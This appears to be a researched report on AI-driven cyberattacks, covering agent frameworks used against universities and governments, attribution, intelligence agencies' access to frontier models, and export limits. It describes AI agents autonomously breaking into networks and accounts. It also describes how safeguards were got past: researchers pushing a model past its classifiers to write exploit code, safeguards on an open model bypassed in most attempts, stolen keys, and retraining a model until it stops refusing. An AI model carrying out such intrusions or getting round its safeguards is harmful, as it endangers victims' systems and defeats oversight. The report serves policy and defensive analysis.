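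The evidence about a second university is weaker. In another session, the operator gave the agents a connection into that university's network, which ran the same software, and directed them to attack other machines there. Amazon inferred that the operator had got in through the same flaw, but the operator could have gained access another way, such as with a stolen password. Greig reports the second breach as fact, but The Hacker News notes that Amazon has not confirmed it.

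In this session, the agents chose the methods, but a human operator still chose the universities, set the goal and, at the second university, supplied the way in. An intelligence officer who directs a hacking team has a similar role.

### Who ran the agents

Amazon attributes the campaign to a China-linked actor with moderate confidence. The operator wrote in Simplified Chinese and set the server's clock to China Standard Time, and Amazon thinks the universities were likely to interest China. Amazon did not connect the campaign to a known group or establish that any government was involved, so the campaign counts as state-linked rather than state-sponsored.

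A case from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows the risk of inferring state involvement from language and clock times alone. The campaign was largely autonomous and run from Zhuhai, in southern China. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, describes the person responsible as an opportunist and "not a state program". This person combined a permissive model, an open-source framework and exploit code that was already public. The agent chose targets indiscriminately, which would be of little use to an intelligence service that wants one organisation's files.

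The use of Cairn doesn't indicate a state attacker either, because anyone can download it. The security company Gambit reported in September that a group seeking money had used it against online retailers. Eyal Sela, who leads Gambit's threat research, told Greig that Cairn is less predictable than ARTEX because Cairn's makers did not design it around the steps of a hacking operation.

The choice of victims is the best sign of a state's interest, because universities hold valuable research. But universities also have powerful computers and many loosely managed servers, which attract criminals and hobbyists. The open control panel would be surprising from a careful intelligence service but less so from a contractor, and China's services use many contractors.

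### The criminal zero-day and a false story about it

Investigators who have only a finished exploit cannot directly observe AI's role in finding the flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group had only the finished exploit for a zero-day that it reported in May 2026. Several prominent criminals had planned together to use it in a mass attack.

Besides the tutorial-like explanations and the invented severity score, the script had detailed help menus and the tidy layout of a textbook example. People have little reason to invent an official-looking score for a flaw they intend to keep secret, but a model imitating published examples might well add one.

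These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker signs that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google still has high confidence that AI helped with both. It argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, of a kind that ordinary scanning tools tend to miss and the best language models are good at noticing. This makes discovery by AI plausible, but human researchers also find such mistakes.

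Some coverage badly misreported the case. The website Security Unlocked said that the Chinese espionage group UNC2814 had built the exploit with Google's Gemini model and used it in a live attack. If that were true, it would be among the clearest public evidence that a state had used an AI-built zero-day.

Google's report contradicts each part of the story. According to Google, the culprits were criminals who probably did not use Gemini, and Google may have stopped the attack. The report mentions UNC2814 only in a separate passage and does not connect the group to this exploit. The website may have combined the two passages.

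The planned mass attack also fits criminals better than spies. Google's Hultquist explained in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that criminals have to reveal themselves to their victims to extort them. They can't easily keep using a zero-day after that, so their best option is to use it on many targets quickly. An intelligence service has reason to use a zero-day rarely, because it may then keep working for years.

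### Automated attacks on fixed flaws

In November 2026, Google described agent frameworks that study software updates and attack the flaws that the updates repair. Russian-speaking hackers ran one of these frameworks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe the hackers' attack was the first that AI ran from start to finish with no human involvement.

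Google calls the system exploit_agent. It combines frontier models with models that run on the hackers' own machines, and it automatically launches the exploits it writes.

"No person involved" applies only to the individual intrusions. People wrote the system, connected it to the models, started it and presumably chose which software it should watch. The claim is still stronger than Anthropic's about GTG-1002, whose operators approved each move from looking for flaws to exploiting them.

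Data on the hackers' staging server, a machine they used to support the attacks, pointed to victims among French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named no group or state, and based its description of the hackers as Russian-speaking on comments in their code. Russian-speaking criminals are common, so the language is weak evidence that the group is linked to any state. One of the group's scripts also deleted rival hackers' tools from websites it had broken into. Criminals competing for the same websites have an obvious reason to do that, whereas a spy might prefer to disturb as little as possible.

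The attacks were fast but left many traces for investigators to find. This approach would be a poor fit for an intelligence service that wants to read a single company's files undetected for a year.

Speed also produces many exploits that don't work. After PHP's developers released their emergency updates on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work and AI had probably written them. An attacker with a test server could have tried them all automatically and kept the few that worked.

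The repair of MONAI Label shows how long such attackers can have to study a public fix before users can install it. The maintainers added a fix to the program's public code on 19 October, about six weeks after the Cairn campaign began. On 21 November, according to The Hacker News, users still had no fixed version to install. A system like exploit_agent could have studied the fix throughout that month. On 24 November, Constantin reported that the flaw was on the list kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and that the government had told its agencies to patch it.

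Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One would expect such an increase if AI were making zero-days easier to find. But a count of exploited flaws does not show who found them or how, and some of the increase could come from better detection. August may also have been an unusual month.

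### Intrusions at governments and their suppliers

The Israeli security company Dream investigated a case that looks more like espionage. Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026) describes eight AI agents that attacked a Taiwanese government network over four days at the start of July. The agents broke in, took over accounts and stole data with little human oversight. Dream suspects that the attackers had links to China. Security Arsenal relies on the Financial Times and other coverage of Dream's findings.

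Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* appears to describe the same operation. The agents got in through flaws that an ordinary security test could have found, and they looked up attack methods in public databases during the operation. They also took control of 85 accounts by guessing passwords, without anyone testing each account by hand. The Cairn agents got nothing from a similar method, so the difference in results may come mainly from how well each organisation protected its passwords.

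If the accounts are right, the agents in this operation started with a chosen government target and went on to steal data. The accounts do not establish that the operation needed a zero-day, since the flaws may have been mistakes in how the network's owner set up its servers.

Security Arsenal calls the attack on Taiwan apparently the first fully autonomous operation against a government target, while Google described the exploit_agent attacks four months later as the first with no human at any stage. Both claims can be true only because people use "autonomous" loosely. Although the attack on Taiwan had minimal oversight, a person may still have made the important decisions.

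Greig reports that Microsoft made a firmer attribution in another case, saying that Chinese state-backed hackers used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise, whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. Attackers who break into such a supplier may be able to reach its customers too. But the use of an agent framework such as ARTEX does not by itself show that AI found a flaw, or which parts of the attack a person carried out.

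ARTEX, which the FBI warned about in November, has also appeared in attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. In one attack on South Korean banks, a Chinese-speaking hacker used it with Claude and left Claude session histories in folders that anyone could open, according to BleepingComputer's reporting, which Bot Mutiny summarises. As with Cairn, the framework's presence is weak evidence of who was using it.

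Google has seen attackers use Cairn and another open-source framework, PentAGI, against the American aerospace industry and organisations across Asia. Greig reports intrusions at aerospace companies, but Otto writes only that the activity targeted an aerospace organisation, so it is unclear how far the attackers got. Google also described a China-linked group that was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Investigators would find much less evidence of a private framework on a well-protected server than they found on the open Cairn panel.

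Few public cases have good evidence of both what the AI did and a government's involvement. Investigators could read the Cairn agents' work in detail but could not say who employed the operator. Microsoft named a state in the ConnectWise case, but AI's contribution there is less clear. The table compares the better-documented cases with the two Chinese groups from Anthropic's reports.

| Actor | Attribution | Who found the flaw | New or known flaw | Human role | Confirmed result |
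|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored, high confidence | Claude | Unclear | Chose targets and approved the main steps | A handful of intrusions |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking; no government role shown | Agents | New | Set up the agents and joined some intrusions | Flaws and exploits confirmed in its own laboratory; break-ins not tied to them |
| Cairn operator | China-linked, moderate confidence; no government role shown | Agents | New | Chose the targets and goal; supplied access to a second network | Full control of one university server |
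| Criminals in Google's May report | Criminal | AI probably helped, judging from the code | New | Planned a mass attack; otherwise unclear | An exploit, which Google may have stopped them from using |
| Operators of exploit_agent | Russian-speaking; no group or state named | AI worked it out from the published fix | Known and already fixed | Built and started the system | Automated intrusions; victim data pointed to French websites |
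| Attackers of the Taiwanese network | Suspected China-linked | Agents | Not shown to be a zero-day | Little oversight | Network breached and data stolen, according to Dream |

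## What governments have said and disclosed

Intelligence services and police forces can get evidence that AI companies and security firms can't, because they intercept foreign communications, recruit informants and help victims recover from cyberattacks. A government might therefore know that a rival's intelligence service had used AI to find a flaw and attack with it, even if the attackers left no exposed server for anyone else to find.

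Governments publish little of what they know about using AI to find software flaws and attack with them. They warn about attacks by others, usually without giving the evidence. The public learns about governments' own use of AI mainly from budgets, testimony and officials who speak anonymously to journalists.

### American warnings about AI attacks

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI campaigns against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It called the campaigns "SI-enabled", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, an executive order directs agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", so the wording does not suggest that the attackers have an unusually powerful model.

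According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the hackers' tools automate the steps from studying a target to stealing its data, but people still direct the attacks. The FBI published technical indicators that defenders can look for on their own networks, so it offered more than an assertion that attacks are happening. It named no victims, gave no count of incidents, blamed no group or country, and offered no evidence that a state is behind the attacks.

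Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, the open-source agent framework that Amazon's decoy servers also recorded. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI had already traced malicious use of ARTEX to at least August, soon after its July release. The framework disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A search of web records up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, about 90 per cent of which first appeared after that. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

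In the same week as the FBI's warning, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in the United States involving agent frameworks, and named ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI and two others. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. This evidence is first-hand because CISA worked on the incidents itself. But CISA did not say how many incidents there were or how many were successful break-ins, so its statement could describe serious breaches or only failed attempts.

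CISA also said that the frameworks make attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion about earlier AI campaigns, which relied on familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and default passwords.

Companies have been more specific about who used these tools. Microsoft reported in October that Storm-0940, its name for the group behind the ConnectWise attack, had AI agents try to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Microsoft considers the group aligned with the Chinese state. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a campaign by Vapor Panda, a group based in China, against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers planted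 malware at nine of the organisations. Signing in to accounts and planting malware don't require a new flaw, so these cases are better evidence that AI is speeding up state-linked intrusions than that it is finding zero-days for them.

The FBI was more willing to name a country in 2025. One of its officials said that China and criminal groups had made the broadest use of AI, according to TechSpot. The criminals used it for fake business profiles and more convincing deceptive emails, among other things. In little more than a year, the FBI went from publicly raising concerns about AI that helps hackers write to raising them about AI that carries out much of the intrusion.

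On 23 November, CISA added the MONAI Label flaw, which the Cairn agents had found, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Constantin reports that CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. A listing confirms that somebody has used a flaw, but not who did so or whether AI found it. Amazon had published its account of the campaign three days earlier, so CISA may have relied on Amazon's evidence rather than its own.

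### How earlier forecasts have fared

British intelligence assessments use probability terms with fixed numerical ranges, so outsiders can check the NCSC's forecasts against events. In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" (at least a 95 per cent chance) increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It judged that the more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely" (roughly a 25 to 35 per cent chance) before 2025.

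The judgement about advanced uses held up. The first public case in which AI did most of an operation, the GTG-1002 campaign, took place in September 2025. The judgement about volume and impact is harder to test because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI.

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. Google's November 2026 report on exploit_agent described intrusions with no human involvement, but they used flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, so it is debatable whether they were "advanced". The models that took over the Zero Energy range showed that the ability to carry out fully automated advanced attacks existed before 2027, at least in a test.

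The forecast isn't plainly wrong, since it left about one chance in three that such attacks would come sooner, but the NCSC probably expected slower progress than there has been. The same assessment also judged that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers. That judgement was more accurate, since the systems that turn software updates into exploits do shorten that time.

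In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could sharply change the threat within months. The PHP flaws, exploit_agent and the campaigns that the FBI and CISA described all came in the months that followed. The warning has held up well, but it would have been hard to prove wrong, because the alliance said AI could help both attackers and defenders and did not say what would count as a sharp change.

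### Accusations against China and China's answer

American officials who name a country seldom give their evidence in public. At a Senate hearing on 28 April 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked General Joshua Rudd how China's military uses AI. Rudd leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force. He wanted to keep the details for a closed session, and agreed only that it was "quite clear" that China's military does use AI (transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Military use of AI includes everything from planning deliveries to analysing satellite pictures, so his answer is no evidence that China uses AI to find software flaws.

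Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, went further at the same hearing, saying that AI speeds up every stage of an attack and that America's adversaries were using it "to outcompete us". She cited no cases or figures. The committee was reviewing the military's budget request, so the witnesses had a reason to stress the threat. They may also have been right, since Anthropic had already published its account of GTG-1002.

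China's foreign ministry responded to Anthropic's account by saying that China does not support hacking. The ministry did not rebut specific evidence, but Anthropic had published little. A government would probably issue the same denial whether or not the accusation was true, so the denial is little evidence either way. It could also be true if a contractor like iSoon had acted on its own initiative.

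### The NSA and Anthropic's models

The public record of an intelligence service's own access to frontier models is fullest for the NSA. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 19 April, cited two sources who said the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift some limits on how the military could use its models. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model, but most other organisations with access were using it to look for flaws in their own systems. The NSA did not respond to questions, and Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment.

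Nine days later, at the April hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked Rudd whether the NSA or Cyber Command was testing the model. Rudd would not discuss a particular model, but said "we're looking at all models" with enough power. Slotkin said she would take this as a yes unless he corrected her, then moved straight to another topic. This exchange is the closest thing in the public record to a confirmation from the agency's head.

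In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive work, with help from about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency (as relayed by Tom's Hardware in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The newspaper's anonymous sources expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with any active operation.

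TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* summarises the same article more cautiously, saying that the agency had begun "exploring" offensive use. This distinction matters for the threat model because an agency can explore offensive use by checking whether a model can write an exploit on a test machine, without breaking into someone's network as actual use would require.

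A New York Times report in August supports the cautious version. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and evaluate how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If they are right, the NSA has at least studied the early steps of the capability chain against foreign targets. The officials did not say that the NSA had used a flaw discovered by AI to break into a network. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them spoke to both.

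TechRepublic also reports that the NSA used Mythos on its own systems before it started testing Microsoft's products. Those products run on both American and foreign networks, so searching them for flaws can serve either defense or attack. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is supposed to determine whether the agency tells Microsoft about a flaw or withholds it, but decisions on individual flaws are usually secret.

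### A senator's claim and its correction

In June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The Economist repeated the remark, and it spread widely online. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that The Economist's defence editor then cited an American official as saying Warner had misunderstood. The work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own networks so it can fix the weaknesses.

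Red-teaming is good evidence that the government was using the model defensively. It is weaker evidence of how well the model could attack foreign networks, because an agency knows far more about its own systems than about a rival's and may give its testers initial access. The correction did not include the number of systems the model had entered or how quickly it entered them. The public evidence consists of a senator's memory of a conversation and an unnamed official's correction, which a journalist posted.

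The same official said the red teams had since lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. Some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5 that month, after the Trump administration restricted its export. The government had lifted those restrictions by late August.

### Access on the record

On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in Maryland that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one only to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA was using or whether any company had given it an unreleased model. He said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied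 with the law.

An executive order of 2 June allows developers to voluntarily give the government, including the NSA, access to a sufficiently capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order also directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to measure models' hacking abilities in secret, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

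Secret tests would leave outsiders with less evidence about what the best models can do. The letter cites reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI and Britain's AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction did not stop all publication. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and a government may be more willing to publish test results for a rival country's models than for its own companies' models.

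CISA, whose job is defence, got Mythos later than the NSA did. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA had no access. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency got full access about a week before 17 June but still had no clear guidance from the White House. The NSA, which collects foreign intelligence, therefore had a head start of nearly two months. This does not prove that the government put attack before defence, since the NSA also protects military networks.

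In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the CIA and the NSA were also having trouble testing or using the latest versions of ChatGPT because classified networks were short of Nvidia's most advanced chips. OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to federal customers in August, the month after their public release, through a government-approved version of its business service. This shows that agencies can buy access, but not that an intelligence service uses the models for classified work, let alone to attack anyone.

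In November, OpenAI also gave NATO its most advanced AI for cybersecurity. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with the company's help in an exercise that month. The exercise is evidence that people are learning to use the technology, but not of what they would do with it in an operation.

### Cyber Command's plans

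Cyber Command asked Congress for 138 million dollars for AI in cyber operations in the 2027 fiscal year, up from 5 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) quotes budget documents that list offensive operations among the purposes. The command wants AI to help choose targets, plan missions and work out what each mission depends on, so that operators can give commanders more options faster. It also plans to adopt agent frameworks and provide language models at several classification levels.

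None of the quoted offensive aims mentions finding flaws or writing exploits. Either could fall under a broader heading or a secret budget, and public documents of this kind are unlikely to reveal it. The request is also evidence only of what the command wants to buy. The command expects the sum to fall to 47 million dollars by 2030, which would fit short-term spending on pilot projects and equipment better than a large permanent programme.

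The American government acknowledges that it conducts offensive cyber operations. Rudd told the Senate that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024. He said it had also supported Operation Absolute Resolve, the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He did not define "mission," and the count may include defending networks. He also did not say that AI was used in any of the missions. All the 2025 missions took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

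Sutton told the senators that defense alone was no longer enough, and that the government must urgently give its own operators the AI tools its adversaries were using. In written testimony to the House a week earlier, Sutton (2026) had called the effect of AI on cyber operations "both an opportunity and a challenge". These clear statements of intent make future offensive use by the United States more likely than if its officials had promised restraint, but they don't establish that it has begun.

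### What is public about each government

Britain is in a similar position to the United States, but at an earlier stage. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through AISI. The NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, also reviewed the design of AISI's hardest range. British officials can therefore closely observe what the best models can do, but their access for testing doesn't show that Britain has used a model in an attack.

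China's automated hacking competitions, its rule on reporting software flaws and the iSoon leak show that the country is interested in automation and has a supply of flaws. For Russia and North Korea, the evidence in the cases described earlier comes from American companies that watched suspected operators use their models, rather than from either government.

The table separates the different kinds of evidence about governments' own use.

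| Organisation | Kind of evidence | What is public | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Access | Wants all commercial models | Deputy director, on the record |
| NSA | Defensive use | Tested American networks with Mythos | Anonymous officials |
| NSA | Offensive use | Explored Mythos for attacks and for finding weaknesses in foreign networks; no confirmed break-in | Anonymous sources |
| Cyber Command | Stated intention | AI for choosing targets and planning offensive missions | Budget documents |
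| GCHQ | Access | Mythos, through AISI | British officials, according to Axios |
| NATO | Use in an exercise | Operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help | Tucker |
| China's military | Use of an unspecified kind | Uses AI | Rudd, without details |

### Why the record is lopsided

Most published cases of AI hacking involve Chinese, Russian or North Korean suspects, while most published detail about government programmes concerns the United States. Neither pattern reliably shows who uses AI most.

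Most of the public cases involve states other than the United States because American companies run most of the closed frontier models and publish most of the reports, which leave out uses that the companies permit. An American intelligence service would also classify its own operations. A foreign ministry that it hacked might never notice, and if it did, its government might not want to reveal what it had lost or how it had detected the intrusion.

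Public information about government programmes is skewed towards the United States because Congress holds open hearings, the Pentagon publishes part of its budget, and journalists in Washington have sources inside the agencies. Much less comes out of China, Russia or North Korea. A reader who relied on budgets and testimony alone might conclude that only the United States was preparing to attack with AI.

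A careful intelligence service in any country could avoid both kinds of exposure by running an open-weight model, or one it had trained itself, on its own computers. Even a victim who detected the intrusion might never learn that AI was involved.

The public cases therefore over-represent users of American commercial models and people who left a server open. Both groups may be less skilled than the services that nobody has caught. They may also have turned to AI because they lacked specialists, in which case the best services could be using it less than the published cases suggest.

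A government's silence is almost no evidence of whether it uses AI to find and exploit software flaws. Suppose that such use has a 5 per cent chance of being publicly confirmed each year, and that false confirmations never happen. A year without disclosure should then lower an initial 50 per cent estimate of use only to about 49 per cent.

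## Whether limits on access to models hold states back

An intelligence service that loses its AI account during an operation, or can only get a weaker model, has to do more of the work by hand. AI companies and governments have tried to impose these limits through safeguards, vetting and, for 18 days in June 2026, an export ban.

A service can get a model in four ways. It can open an account with an AI company, use stolen or resold access, run an open-weight model on its own computers, or get help from a willing or unwilling developer in its own country.

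| Route | Who can observe the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial account | The AI company | The company, or a government that restricts the company |
| Stolen or resold access | The AI company, though it may mistake the user for the real customer; any reseller | The company, the real customer or the reseller |
| Open-weight model on the service's own computers | Nobody outside the service | Nobody, once the service has a copy |
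| Domestic developer | The developer, unless the service runs its own copy; their government | The developer, if it is free to refuse; otherwise only their government |

Few countries have their own developer of frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski treat only the United States and China as producers of such models, and estimate that the two countries account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them. Russian, North Korean and Iranian services therefore depend mainly on the other three routes, and Britain depends largely on an ally's goodwill for access.

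### Commercial accounts

A hacker with a commercial account can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but strong safeguards limit what the hacker can do with it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but the two have different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable 5 and what it produces, and block work that could help an attacker. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the limit will usually get help only with harmless work.

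Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. This offers only limited reassurance, because Fable 5 was on public sale for only about nine weeks of that period and the Mythos models never were. Anthropic can also report only what it detected, and a hacker whom its classifiers keep blocking might go elsewhere, which would lead to the same finding.

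The finding suggests that state-linked hackers such as GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 were using weaker models than they wanted, though those models were good enough for the thefts and exploits that Anthropic described.

The one exception to the clean record was a case of illicit distillation. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Forkast reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which left little time to copy much. Anthropic had earlier complained publicly of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If that count is roughly right, checks on new customers do not keep out a determined organisation, though they may help the company find it afterwards.

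Safeguards may limit what a copied model can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that Kimi K3 was relatively poor at hacking because the American models' safeguards kept answers about hacking out of its training material. Any such gap did not last long, because Kimi K3's successor was much better at hacking three months later.

### Stolen and resold access

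Stolen access usually means a stolen key, the code that a customer's software uses to reach the model. The thief can use the model at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys, according to Anthropic. Members of an extortion gang used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In every case the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

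No one has shown that any of those users worked for a state. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a case closer to state use, in which two groups associated with China sought anonymous access to commercial models on a large scale. One of them, UNC5673, has mostly targeted governments in South and South-East Asia and used tools for pooling many accounts.

A stolen key hides who is asking, but the AI company can still read the requests, and its safeguards still apply. The thief gets free computing but can do no more with the model than the real customer could. Buying resold access is riskier for an intelligence service. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' passwords. A service that used such a seller could reveal its targets and unpublished exploits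 to criminals, and might not get the model it paid for.

Stealing access from a vetted organisation would be worth much more, because that access might come with fewer safeguards. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and Anthropic reports that all of them failed. A state might do better, because it can be patient and recruit an insider. Each organisation that joins a vetted programme also gives a state another target.

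### The June 2026 export directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

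The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 also identified them, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the finding, but if its tests are right, a foreign intelligence service could have done this work without Fable 5 by using Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the directive did not cover.

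On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists the directive as revoked. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 went back only to vetted partners. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

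OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI released the model publicly in July.

The ban's legal basis may matter for longer than the ban did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) calls it novel for the department to treat giving someone access to a model as an export. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered a model's weights. A government that can restrict access to a model, not just its weights, can cut off foreign users within hours.

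The episode provides almost no evidence about whether such bans hold states back. It was short, it applied to allies and adversaries alike, and no public evidence shows that an intelligence service abandoned or delayed anything because of it. Any service that did lose access had an alternative four days into the ban, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

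The harm from limiting access is better documented than whether it holds states back. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. They conclude that access to a frontier model is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days. Some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5.

### What vetted access has bought

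Vetted access is narrower than a ban and is meant to give defenders a head start. A company gives only organisations it has checked access to its models' strongest hacking abilities, and sells everyone else a weaker model or the same one with safeguards. Anthropic began doing this with Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its most capable models for exploit work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

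The length of that head start depends on when a comparable model became available to anyone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that one already has. They report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Z.ai announced the model in mid-August and published the weights after about two weeks of tests with selected security firms. Counting from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April, defenders had a head start of a little under five months.

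They may have had longer, because GLM-5.3 may not be as good as Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles. GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August puts that in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures are more favourable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both at building exploits.

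Either way, defenders have used only part of the time that limits on access gave them. An intelligence service that started using GLM-5.3 in September could look for the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers and expect most of them to be still unpatched.

Fasano and colleagues also found that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison comes from a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer. It matters less for states than for ordinary criminals, because a service that runs the model on its own computers can train it further until it no longer refuses. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so a small service could afford the computers to run it.

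### Moonshot's data removal

Developers can't supervise an open-weight model after release, so some have tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

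| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Much of the rest probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. The released model still roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

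The difference between 81 and 90.5 per cent matters little to an intelligence service working on a private copy of a program, because the service can try again. It could also train the model on the missing material, or download DeepSeek's model, which already scores higher. One developer's restraint therefore achieves little unless its competitors show the same restraint.

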